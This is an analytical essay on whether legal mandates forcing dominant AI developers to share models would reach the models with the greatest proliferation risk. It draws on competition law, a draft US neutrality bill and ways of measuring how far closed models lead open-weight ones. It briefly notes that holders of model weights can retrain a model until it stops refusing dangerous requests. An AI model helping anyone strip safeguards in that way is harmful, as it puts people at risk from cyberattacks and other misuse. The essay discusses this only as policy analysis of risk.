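# Would Compelled Access to a Dominant Firm's AI Models Fall on Those with the Highest Marginal Proliferation Risk?

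## The argument and the terms it uses

Thousands of businesses build their products on AI models that a handful of developers train. A start-up that sells legal software, for example, usually rents a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and pays by the amount of text it processes. The developer may also own a stake in a competitor. OpenAI's investment fund has invested in Harvey, a legal start-up that uses OpenAI's models. Ramzanali and Rajan observe in *AI Neutrality* (2026) that no US law stops OpenAI from favouring Harvey over other legal start-ups.

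An *access mandate* is a legal duty on a developer to let others use its model. Supporters want to keep the developers of the best models from deciding who may compete in every business that depends on those models. Critics worry that, because the most capable models can help with cyberattacks or work on dangerous pathogens, a mandate could bring that help to people who did not have it, which is what *proliferation* means here. A mandate looks most useful for models that offer something no other developer can, and those may also be the models for which wider access is most dangerous.

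### Weights, hosted access and the open-weight frontier

The *weights*, or parameters, of a model are the numbers set during training that determine its output for a given input. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, as Taboga reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer and can alter it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

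Most leading US developers don't release the weights of their best models and instead sell *hosted access*. The model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and customers send it requests through an app or their own software. The operator can check who the customers are, limit their use and cut them off, whereas a model on someone's own machines is hard or impossible to monitor, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues explain in *Beyond Release* (2025). A mandate could require either hosted access or a transfer of the weights, and which one it requires matters a good deal for risk.

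An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download. Websites can take a file down, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall the copies already made. The *open-weight frontier* is the set of the most capable open-weight models at a given date. A closed model's *capability lead* is its distance ahead of that frontier, measured in benchmark points or months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lead of the best closed models at only several months. Many closed models have no lead, because developers still sell older and cheaper models that open-weight models can match.

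### Dominance and the proposals for a mandate

A firm is *dominant* when its customers have so few good alternatives that it can raise prices or turn buyers away without losing much business. The economics of the best AI models favour dominance. Training one costs a great deal and each further use costs little, so the average cost falls as sales grow, which gives the biggest seller an advantage. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among less capable models and saw less need for competition policy there. The argument below relies on this difference between the two markets.

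No company has secured a lasting lead in the market for AI models. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of business spending on hosted access to models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI had held half the market at the end of 2023. Ramzanali and Rajan fear a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has a monopolist's power for the months after a major release. Even such brief dominance can ruin a customer. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran by default on a version of Anthropic's model Claude. In mid-2025, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic told the start-up that its direct access to Claude models would end within five days. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also sold its own coding tool.

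Their remedy is a *neutrality rule*, which would require a developer to treat similarly situated customers alike in price, speed and quality of service, and to treat its own products no better. The rule allows exceptions, including for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes similar duties, but only for firms that observable evidence shows to be gatekeepers. Both proposals concern hosted access, and neither would make a developer hand over weights.

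### Marginal risk

The remaining term, *marginal risk*, comes from the debate over whether developers should publish weights at all. It means the risk that a release or access decision adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools, which are the *baseline*. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built an assessment method around this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, because many warnings about open models described what a model could do without comparing that with what people could do before it was released. A model that recites facts about a pathogen from Wikipedia adds little risk. Image models that anyone can adapt to make sexual pictures of a particular person added a lot, because older tools required more skill and closed image models had guardrails against this use.

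The baseline for a mandate is the world without it, which includes every open-weight model and whatever the developer already sells. If anybody with a credit card can use a model today, an order to serve one more start-up may add almost no risk, however far ahead of other models it is.

### The argument

With these terms the argument is short. Lines (1), (2) and (4) are assumptions, and the other two follow from them.

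1. Access is worth compelling only where rivals lack a substitute.
2. A downloadable model is a substitute up to its own capability level.
3. So a mandate matters only for models ahead of the open-weight frontier.
4. Marginal risk is near zero at or below that frontier and positive above it.
5. So a mandate matters only where marginal risk is positive.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a general capability index and, with its safeguards removed, can carry out 20 of 100 test attacks on computer systems. Suppose also that a dominant developer sells two closed models, Par and Crest. Par also scores 60 and can carry out 20 of the attacks. Crest scores 75 and can carry out 55.

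Suppose the developer cuts off a start-up that makes a coding tool. If the start-up was using Par, it can switch to the open-weight model, losing some time and money. An attacker barred from Par can do the same, so a mandate covering Par would change little for either of them. If the start-up was using Crest, no open-weight model makes up the missing 15 points, and it may lose its customers to the developer's own tool. An attacker barred from Crest can't get the further 35 attacks anywhere else either. An order to open up Crest would let the start-up compete again, but it would also create some chance that those 35 attacks reach a person who would use them. The size of that chance depends on who gets access and whether they get a monitored service or the weights.

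### How firm the assumptions are

Assumption (1), that compulsion is worthwhile only where rivals have no substitute, is close to *indispensability*, a condition that some competition law requires before a firm can be forced to deal. Some who want a mandate don't accept this assumption. Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality rule would apply broadly to developers who offer hosted access, whether or not a customer could go elsewhere, because they object to a supplier picking winners among its customers. A reader who shares that view can see some point in a mandate even for Par.

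The weakest of the three is (2), that a download can stand in for a closed model of the same capability. Taboga's study of Kimi K3 is the best recent test of this. At its launch the model ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability benchmarks, so on capability alone it was a near-substitute for almost any model on sale. But customers often buy a complete service rather than a set of weights. Kimi K3 produced text at less than half the speed of the two models ranked above it, and Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions when demand exceeded its computing capacity. Taboga adds that switching costs, bundling with other products and trust in the supplier also protect an incumbent, even when comparable weights are free.

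Running a large model in-house is not cheap either. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the chips to run DeepSeek v3, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, cost at least $256,000, not including servers. A business can instead rent the chips or pay a hosting company to run the model, so this expense makes using the model harder but not impossible. In *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, the US telecommunications agency NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to change competition much among makers of the most advanced models, but expected them to help smaller firms enter the market for applications. A mandate is mostly meant to help those smaller firms, so (2) seems roughly right for many of them and wrong for some.

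Where it is wrong, the conclusion weakens in the mandate's favour. A start-up that cannot run the open-weight model well enough to keep its customers would gain from guaranteed access to Par, and Par gives an attacker nothing new. So a mandate would probably help competition in some cases with almost no loss of security. In those cases, though, rivals lack service and reliability, whereas a mandate's supporters usually have in mind rivals that lack capability.

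Assumption (4), about where the risk lies, has credible support. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They recommend the most intensive testing for an open release that exceeds the best closed models, standard evaluation for one that equals them, and lighter evaluation for one well below them. The paper is about a developer's choice to publish weights rather than a court's order to serve a customer, but the same reasoning applies.

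It carries over only approximately, because a model that leads on a general index may not lead in any dangerous capability. If Crest had been better than the open-weight model at drafting contracts but no better at attacking computers, rivals would have wanted it just as much and an attacker would have gained nothing. "Positive above the frontier" is therefore only a presumption, which an assessor has to check for each hazard. There is little evidence to support such checks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and Tse and colleagues note that most current evaluations still do not measure models systematically against a baseline.

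The term "near zero" also needs care. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even when each looks acceptable alone. The same could happen with mandates if each order is measured against the risk left by the previous one, because each will then seem to add little.

### Overlap and net harm

If all three assumptions hold, conclusion (5) establishes an *overlap*, meaning that every model for which a mandate matters is also one for which wider access adds some risk. Let *B* be the benefit a mandate brings to competition and *R* the expected harm from the risk it adds. The argument shows that *R* is above zero wherever *B* is, but *R* could be one dollar or a trillion. The argument therefore doesn't show that *R* is larger than *B*, or that mandates do more harm than good.

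To reach *net harm*, the argument needs a further premise that the added harm exceeds the gain for the models in the overlap. Nothing in (1) to (5) supplies that premise, and marginal risk can't supply it because it measures only the added harm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no way to weigh the marginal benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and that it leaves out the opportunity cost of not releasing.

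The claim that a mandate falls on the models with the highest marginal risk, and not just some risk, also assumes that risk grows with a model's lead over its rivals, so that opening up a model a year ahead is more dangerous than opening up one a month ahead. That is plausible, but the gain to competition presumably grows with the lead too, since a rival loses more when it is shut out of a model that is far ahead. The crux is which grows faster, an empirical question whose answer could differ between a neutrality rule with security exceptions and an order to hand over weights.

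### Who makes the assessment, and how

Ramzanali and Rajan describe three ways to impose a neutrality rule in the United States. Congress could pass a statute, the Federal Trade Commission could write a regulation, or a court could order neutrality as an antitrust remedy. They also describe a fourth route, voluntary agreement among developers, which would not be a mandate. A commentary from the think tank Brookings, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, adds state legislatures and sees opportunities in Europe. The question may therefore come before a judge weighing a remedy, an official at a competition authority or a legislative staffer marking up a draft bill.

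The assessor follows much the same steps for each of them. The assessor first identifies which models the mandate would reach, measures how far those models lead the open-weight frontier, and establishes what access the mandate would add to what the developer already sells. The assessor then estimates the added risk for each hazard and the gain to competition at the same lead, and weighs the risk against the gain.

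## Step 1: Find out which models the mandate would reach

Every access mandate has a *trigger*, the conditions that must hold before a court or an authority can make a developer deal. Most triggers depend on the firm's size, on whether it used to supply the customer, or merely on whether it sells a model at all, rather than on whether the model has a capability lead. The argument's first assumption, that access is worth compelling only where rivals lack a substitute, therefore doesn't describe most real mandates well. An assessor has to read the trigger and determine whether it would catch Crest (the imaginary closed model 15 points ahead of any downloadable one), Par (which has no lead), or both.

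### Indispensability in EU law

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits dominant firms from abusing their position. Refusing to supply a rival is an abuse only in limited circumstances, which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, developed in three cases.

In *Magill* (1995), Irish and British broadcasters refused to license their programme listings to a publisher who wanted to print a weekly guide to all the channels. No such guide existed, viewers wanted one, and nobody could make one without the listings. The Court ruled against the broadcasters. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a much larger competitor's home-delivery network, and the Court found no abuse. The publisher could use the post, shops and kiosks instead, and these counted as alternatives even if they were worse. It would also have had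 to show that a second network made no economic sense even for a newspaper with the competitor's circulation, not just that a small newspaper couldn't afford one.

The third case, *IMS Health* (2004), concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 zones for reporting sales of medicines. Drug companies had grown so used to the zones that a competitor could hardly sell them data in any other format. *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (Zapata Sevilla, 2024) sums up the standard from the three cases. The input must be indispensable for competing, the refusal must be capable of eliminating competition, and the dominant firm must have no objective justification. Where the input is intellectual property, the refusal must also have kept a new product off the market.

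Par would fail this test because the open-weight model that matches it is an alternative. Under *Bronner*, it remains one even if it is slower or harder to run. So far, the law is consistent with the first assumption.

Crest might fail too, because open-weight models are not the only alternatives. Suppose another developer sells a closed model that scores 74 to anyone who pays. Crest is still 15 points ahead of the open-weight frontier, but a start-up that loses access to it can switch and give up only one point. To be indispensable, a model must therefore lead everything that rivals could download, buy or reasonably build, which is a stricter test than the capability lead defined here. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each took more than a fifth of business spending on hosted models in 2025, so a court that applied *Bronner* strictly might well have found that no model on the market was indispensable.

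The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, was less strict in *Microsoft* (2007). Microsoft had withheld technical information that competing server software needed to work smoothly with Windows PCs. Some competitors sold servers without it, but the court accepted that the information was indispensable because competitors could not stay viable without it. The court also treated a risk to *effective* competition as enough, and accepted harm to technical development in place of a specific new product. Zapata Sevilla cites commentators who think this relaxed the conditions considerably. He also cites the legal scholar Inge Graef, who observes that the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has since imposed similar remedies on Google under less demanding rules on tying and discrimination.

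Applied to AI, *Microsoft* would still tend to reach models with a lead over their rivals. A start-up can run a coding tool on a model that scores 60, but if the dominant developer's own tool runs on one that scores 75, the start-up may not last long. Of all the triggers in existing law, this one fits the first assumption best, because it depends on how much worse a rival would do with the models still available to it.

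### Zapata Sevilla's case for a strict standard

Zapata Sevilla expects disputes over access to arise mainly over the most capable general models. He draws on Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland, who distinguish models for the general public, models for a particular group of users, and models tailored to one person. They expect the advantages of scale to be greatest for models for the general public, and entry to be easier for the other two kinds. He also draws on Vipra and Korinek, who distinguish the frontier from the more competitive market behind it.

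This supports the first assumption as a forecast of where customers will complain. But the forecast is based on market structure, and Zapata Sevilla assumes dominance for the sake of argument because he considers the market too young to say firmly who is dominant. A legal test can also apply well beyond the cases that prompted it.

He wants authorities to return to a strict standard, mainly to protect developers' incentives to invest. But he concedes that indispensability may be too demanding for digital markets, where no legal or physical barrier limits the creation of alternatives, and that the EU courts have been moving away from it. He would therefore relax indispensability and rely mainly on justification. An authority would look for objective signs of intent, such as a developer giving up profit now to hurt competitors later. It would find an abuse only where the refusal had no explanation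 other than shutting out all competition.

Few refusals would violate such a standard, but those that did could involve models without a lead, because liability would depend mainly on the developer's motives and little on the model's capability. A dominant developer could be liable if it took a loss to cut a start-up off from Par, purely to drive the start-up out of business. It would not be liable if it withheld Crest because it was short of computing capacity.

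Zapata Sevilla also discusses a proposal that comes closer to selecting models by danger. Tekla Emborg and Jacob Schaal suggested that competition authorities could use the EU AI Act's category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as a proxy for market power. Zapata Sevilla calls the proxy reasonable but imperfect and finds no legal basis for it. If legislators adopted it, the most hazardous models would be in scope by definition. But the category would not measure a model's lead over others, because the Act presumes systemic risk once the computation used in training passes a fixed amount, which an open-weight model can do as easily as a closed one.

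### Android Auto and models already on sale

Disputes about AI models are likely to involve developers that stop selling access, or that sell to some customers and refuse others. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether indispensability matters in such cases. Zapata Sevilla reports Thomas Höppner's view that it applies to a first refusal but not to ending existing supply, and an opposing view that the case law doesn't support this distinction.

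The Court of Justice settled part of the question in February 2025 in case C-233/23, usually called *Android Auto* after Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. In 2018 Enel X, part of an Italian energy group, asked Google to make its app for finding and booking electric-car charging points work with the system. Google declined, later citing security and the resources needed to write a new template, the software through which apps of a given type connect to Android Auto. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million in 2021, and Google's challenge eventually brought the case to the Court of Justice.

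The charging app worked well on a phone, so Android Auto was not indispensable to Enel X, and under *Bronner* the refusal would not have been an abuse. The Court held that *Bronner* protects infrastructure that a dominant firm has developed solely for its own business. If the firm developed a platform for others to use too, refusing access can be an abuse even when rivals could operate without it, provided access would make their product more attractive to consumers. An authority must still show that the refusal could harm competition.

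Hosted access to an AI model looks much more like Android Auto than like a newspaper's delivery vans. A developer that publishes a price list and technical documentation for outside programmers has built the service for them to use. A dominant developer would therefore struggle to rely on *Bronner* for any model on its price list. The start-up would only have to show that its product is more attractive with the model than without it. This is easy to show for Crest, and possible for Par if Par runs faster or fails less often than the open-weight model.

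The rule still applies only to dominant developers, and a developer that sold nothing better than Par would probably not be dominant. But the law assesses the dominance of a firm in a market, not of a single model. If a developer is dominant because of Crest, the rule covers Par as well as Crest.

*Bronner* still applies to a model that the developer uses only internally. Rivals can therefore get access under EU law most easily to models that paying customers can already use, and least easily to models that nobody outside the developer has. That is mildly reassuring about proliferation, because a model on general sale is already part of the baseline. Models that a developer supplies only to approved users on security grounds are harder to classify. A rival could argue that the developer built such a model for outsiders, and the developer could reply that it never opened the model to app makers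 in general.

Some other abuse cases also require no proof of indispensability. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021) the Court held that the Commission need not prove it where a dominant firm supplies its rivals on unfair terms, which would cover a developer that slows a competitor's service instead of ending it. The same holds where regulation already obliges the firm to give access. Zapata Sevilla concludes that legislators who impose an access duty also make later abuse cases easier to prove. Anyone assessing the reach of an EU bill should therefore include the lawsuits it would make easier.

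### When security justifies a refusal in the EU

The Court in *Android Auto* accepted that a dominant firm may refuse access if granting it would in itself endanger the integrity of the platform or the security of its use, or would be technically impossible. The firm must prove this. The lack of a ready template does not by itself justify refusal. If the firm can write one, it must do so within a reasonable time, and it may ask for an appropriate financial contribution.

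It is unclear how far this helps an AI developer. The Court was concerned with harm to the platform and its users. If an attacker used Crest to break into a hospital's computers, Crest would have worked as built, and the victims would be outsiders. A court could stretch "security" to include them, and EU law recognises other objective justifications too. However, an older case, *Hilti* (1991), supports the opposite view. A maker of nail guns defended its efforts to keep other firms' nails out of its tools by arguing that they were unsafe. The EU court answered that public authorities enforce safety law, and that a dominant firm should not act on its own initiative to remove products it considers dangerous.

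The developer's best reply to *Hilti* is probably the AI Act. As Zapata Sevilla notes, the Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, track serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. A developer that turned away an unvetted customer could therefore argue that it was carrying out a public duty rather than one it had invented. But if monitoring and identity checks would make access safe enough, the reasoning in *Android Auto* suggests that the developer must build them instead of refusing access. A monitored version of Crest would then be the equivalent of the template that Google had not built.

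### US refusal-to-deal law

In the United States, even a monopolist may generally choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket for all four mountains and divided the revenue. The larger company ended the arrangement after Highlands turned down a lower, fixed share. It then refused to sell Highlands any lift tickets for a replacement package, even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict for Highlands because the larger company had given up sales and annoyed its own customers with no convincing business reason other than weakening a competitor.

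The company's conduct mattered because it had dealt with Highlands voluntarily, then stopped, and had turned down money from Highlands that it accepted from everyone else. That reasoning did not depend on the company's three mountains being better than the fourth.

In *Trinko* (2004) the Court kept the exception small. Verizon, the local telephone monopolist in New York, had a statutory duty to lease parts of its network to competitors and had served them badly. A customer of one competitor sued under antitrust law and lost. The Court noted that Verizon had never dealt with its competitors voluntarily and that the services at issue were not on sale to the public. It placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of liability, and said it had never recognised the "essential facilities" doctrine, a lower-court theory that a monopolist must share a facility its competitors can't reasonably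 duplicate. That doctrine would select for models with a lead, much as *Bronner* does, but after *Trinko* a plaintiff can't rely on it. *The Inference Bottleneck* also treats *Trinko* as a limit on compelled dealing as a general remedy.

US law thus comes close to excluding the models that worry security experts most. A model that a developer has never sold resembles Verizon's internal network, so a court is unlikely to order its release. A model that the developer sold to a start-up last month and now withholds resembles the lift tickets, whether the model is Crest or Par.

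### Windsurf

A recent dispute shows how these tests would apply to a real supplier of AI models. Windsurf, the coding start-up that Anthropic cut off in 2025, was a substantial customer. Ramzanali and Rajan report that its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by April, when OpenAI began talks to buy it for $3 billion. News of a deal came out in early May. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice of the cutoff, and a spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Some frustrated users left for competing tools.

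OpenAI never completed the purchase, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, which makes another coding agent, bought the rest of the company. In January 2026, according to press reports that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, Anthropic went further and curtailed the use of its models by a customer's customer, the rival developer xAI, which was reaching the models through the coding tool Cursor.

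A claim by Windsurf under *Aspen Skiing* would probably have failed because US courts seldom find monopoly power in a firm with less than half the market, and Anthropic's share of business spending was about 40% that year. Some facts would have supported the claim, since Anthropic had supplied Windsurf voluntarily, then stopped while still selling the same models to others. But limited capacity would have been a reasonable business justification if Anthropic could have shown that it was the real reason.

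Windsurf also had substitutes. OpenAI and Google both sold capable coding models, and by November 2025 Windsurf's users could choose among more than 20 models, including Anthropic's and open-weight models from China. Windsurf was hurt because it lost the model its users liked best at a few days' notice, while competing tools still had it. The leading example in the case for neutrality therefore doesn't involve an indispensable model. To protect Windsurf, Congress would have needed a mandate that applies even when substitutes exist.

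### The Vanderbilt draft bill

Ramzanali and Rajan supply such a trigger in a sample bill, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published with their paper in January 2026.

Subsection (a), the main rule, prohibits a provider from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably among "similarly situated customers" in its charges, practices or services. The practices include access, speed, limits on the number of requests, reliability, and "version availability" of models. The rule extends to customers that the provider owns, has invested in or partners with, and to customers that have invested in the provider.

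The words "version availability" strongly affect which models the bill reaches. If the developer of Crest finishes a stronger successor and supplies it to a legal start-up in which it holds shares, other legal start-ups in a similar position could immediately demand the successor too, when its lead is probably largest. Without those words, the developer could offer everyone else last year's model and argue that it was treating them equally.

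The wording is less clear about a developer's own products. Ramzanali and Rajan intend the rule to cover the provider's own uses, but the text refers to *customers* that the provider owns or operates. A coding tool that the developer builds in-house, without a separate company, may not count as a customer. On a narrow reading, the developer could give its own tool the new model months ahead of everyone else, which is much of what the rule is meant to stop. On a broad reading, the duty might cover even models that the developer's engineers use internally and that nobody outside the company has used, so the drafters would need to choose between the two readings.

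Subsection (b) bars a provider from bundling a model with products the model doesn't need, favouring its affiliates when computing capacity is short, charging customers for switching or for using several models, or using confidential information from a customer's app to compete with that customer. The provider also may not make access conditional on any of these practices. Subsection (c) requires the provider to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service and on quality of service. These rules affect how providers treat customers and hardly change which models are in scope.

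The definitions in subsection (e) set the mandate's scope. A covered provider is anyone who offers a foundation model using interstate or foreign communications, or who owns or controls such a person. A foundation model is any AI component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. Read literally, this includes a spam filter. The bill has no threshold for revenue, market share, computing power or capability, so it covers Par, Crest and a student's project. Ramzanali and Rajan chose this breadth deliberately. They contrast it with the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an earlier bill against self-preferencing that would have required two federal agencies to designate each platform first.

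A duty with no such threshold has a long legal history. Ramzanali and Rajan trace it to the English courts, which have held innkeepers to a similar duty since at least the fourteenth century, whether or not the inn was the best in town. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, adds grain elevators, wharves and blacksmiths who shod horses. He describes the businesses covered as sharing a family resemblance. They tended to be inputs into many other activities, and something limited competition among them, such as natural monopoly or high switching costs. A supplier could fit that description without being technically ahead of its competitors.

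### The security exception in the draft

Under subsection (d) of the bill, a provider need not serve an entity that a foreign adversary controls, or anyone on a government list of sanctioned parties or of national security, intelligence or law enforcement risks. These exclusions help against known adversaries, but an attacker who signs up through an ordinary-looking company won't be on any list.

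Paragraph (d)(3) should deal with that attacker, but taken literally, it does not permit a provider to refuse service for the sake of protection. Subsection (d) opens by stating that the bill does not *require* a provider to do the things it lists, which in (d)(3) are guarding against malicious or unlawful conduct and dealing with security incidents, so the paragraph only releases providers from a duty to protect anyone. The exceptions that Ramzanali and Rajan call for in the body of their paper would leave a provider free to turn a suspicious customer away.

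This is almost certainly a drafting error, since the opening words suit the first two paragraphs but not the third. A provider would still have a defence under the main rule, because refusing a likely criminal is hardly "unjust or unreasonable" and a likely criminal is not similarly situated to an honest start-up. But it would have to win that argument customer by customer, perhaps after the customer had sued. Lawmakers could fix the paragraph by saying that nothing in the section *prohibits* a provider from protecting against such activity. To discourage pretexts, they could also require the provider to apply the same checks to its own affiliates.

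### A neutrality rule that does look for a gap

The neutrality duties in *The Inference Bottleneck* have a narrower trigger. Regulators would first need evidence that many products depend on the service and that switching would be costly for them. They would also need evidence that there is a sustained gap between the service and its close substitutes on measures customers pay for, and that the provider has expanded into products that compete with its customers' own. They wouldn't need to show that the service is strictly indispensable.

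Crest would probably qualify if its lead lasted. Par might qualify too, because the gap can be in performance or in "governance", which includes reliability and assurances about legal compliance. A bank may find that a hosted model with a compliance guarantee has no close substitute, even though anyone can download an equally capable model. An advantage in governance doesn't help an attacker, so this trigger would sometimes help competition without compelling access to a model that adds risk.

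### The EU Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts duties on large platforms without requiring proof of abuse. The European Commission designates a company as a *gatekeeper* for particular "core platform services", such as search engines, app stores, operating systems and cloud computing. The Act presumes gatekeeper status mainly from size, using thresholds that don't measure the quality of the service. The company needs annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and the service needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

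Generative AI is not on the DMA's list of core platform services. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), completed in April, concluded that the DMA needs no revision but singled out AI and cloud computing for particular attention. By then the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers for 23 services, including Google Search and WhatsApp, and none of the services was a stand-alone AI model.

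The Act does apply to AI tools inside a designated service, which leads to an odd result. *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'* (Peters, 2026) draws on a study by Thibault Schrepel to point out that a firm with great market power in AI but no designated service has no duties under the DMA, while a weaker competitor may have many because it also runs a search engine. Schrepel concludes that authorities should use Article 102 case by case. CCIA, a technology industry association, commissioned the study and has an interest in that conclusion, but the gap is real, and Zapata Sevilla also found that general-purpose models fall outside the Act's categories.

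On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with harmful content and other risks to society. The designation brings risk assessments, audits and access to data for researchers from January 2027, but no duty to supply competitors. Press reports in July had disagreed about which law was involved, and the DSA is easily confused with the Digital Markets Act (DMA). *Chatgpt e Roblox nel mirino dell'UE* (Bonini, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that a "gatekeeper" designation was possible, and linked this to the DMA. *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU's strictest platform rules* (Stan, 2026), published the same day, correctly described the plan as one under the DSA.

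Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think a DMA designation could follow. They write that it "no longer looks far-fetched", since the DMA covers search engines and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. OpenAI would first have to meet the DMA's own thresholds, and the Commission has not announced a designation. The duties would then apply to ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI would have to share ranking, query and click data with other search engines and offer businesses fair conditions of access to the search service, but it would not have to let a rival build on its most capable model.

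The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the size thresholds if an investigation finds that it is an important gateway. It has taken the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure qualify (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*), citing their large, settled customer bases, the cost of switching, and their ability to keep much of the new demand for AI computing within their own ecosystems. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission had still not named either service. Both companies sell hosted access to AI models through their clouds, so a designation could affect the terms on which customers use and combine those models, whether the models are weak or strong.

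Section 19a of Germany's competition act gives its competition authority a comparable power to impose duties on firms of "paramount significance for competition across markets" without proving that they dominate any one market. Zapata Sevilla notes that the firm's overall economic position justifies the intervention, and that the fixed list of prohibited practices may not cover a refusal to give access to a model.

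### Dominance without a model lead: the Google search case

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over its hold on internet search. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google handled about 90% of US searches and had paid Apple, phone makers and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. Mehta acknowledged that Google's search engine was the best in the industry, but the monopoly he found, in search and search advertising, rested on distribution, scale and habit. The case did not address whether Google had the best AI model.

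In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of the data behind its search index and some data about how users interact with results, and to supply them with search results on commercial terms. He also barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser or its AI app Gemini. He included Gemini to stop Google from extending its power in search to AI, although nobody had shown that the app's underlying model was ahead of any other. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government cross-appealed the following month.

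To qualify under the order, a competitor must also meet data security standards and must not pose a risk to US national security. A court that one day compels access to an AI model could set similar requirements.

Which models a mandate reaches depends as much on its timing as on its trigger. Almost five years passed between the Google complaint and the remedy, and more than six between Enel X's first request and the *Android Auto* judgment. The best closed models lead open-weight ones by months. If a court had to find Crest indispensable before ordering access, Crest would probably have become another Par by the time the order took effect, and the start-up would win access to something it could already download. A court could avoid this by ordering access to whatever model the developer sells as its best at any given time, as the words "version availability" would do by statute. The order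 would then cover new models for as long as it lasted, including ones that did not exist when the judge weighed the risk. An assessor should therefore ask whether a mandate names a model or a service. If it names a service, the assessor must also judge the risk of the models that succeed the current one.

None of these cases ended in an order to open up a frontier AI model, and no designation under the DMA has had that effect. *Microsoft* led to the disclosure of technical information, *Android Auto* concerned a car display, and the Google remedy covers search data and results. An assessor therefore has to reason by analogy from these cases about how a mandate over such a model would work.

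| Trigger | Models it would reach | Does it select for a capability lead? |
|---|---|---|
| EU indispensability, strict (*Bronner*) | Only a model that rivals cannot replace by downloading, buying or building another; possibly none at present | Yes, and the lead must also be over other closed models |
| EU indispensability, relaxed (*Microsoft*) | Models without which rivals cannot stay viable | Yes, though a smaller lead may be enough |
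| *Android Auto* | Any model that a dominant developer built for outsiders to use | No |
| Zapata Sevilla's proposed standard | Any model that a dominant developer withholds solely to shut out competitors | No, though he expects disputes mainly at the frontier |
| *Aspen Skiing*, as limited by *Trinko* | Models that a monopolist used to supply and stopped supplying at a cost to itself | No |
| Draft bill by Ramzanali and Rajan | Every model that any provider offers, including the newest version | No |
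| *The Inference Bottleneck* | Services with dependent customers and a sustained gap over substitutes, where the provider competes with its customers | Partly, since a gap in reliability or compliance also counts |
| EU Digital Markets Act | AI tools inside the designated services of gatekeepers | No |
| Google search remedy | No model; search data and results, plus limits on contracts for the Gemini app | No |

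## Step 2: Measure the lead over open-weight models

After identifying the models a mandate would reach, the assessor measures how far each one leads the best model that anyone can download. Published estimates of this lead for 2026 range from about two to ten months. They mostly compare the same few model families, so much of the spread comes from differences in method.

### From a score gap to a lag in months

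A good starting point is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so two models can be compared even if they weren't run on exactly the same tests. The points have no natural meaning. In Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, had 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, had 150, so 20 points corresponded to a little under 14 months of progress.

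An assessor can measure a gap on this scale vertically or horizontally. The vertical gap is the number of points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model today. The horizontal gap, or *lag*, is the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score.

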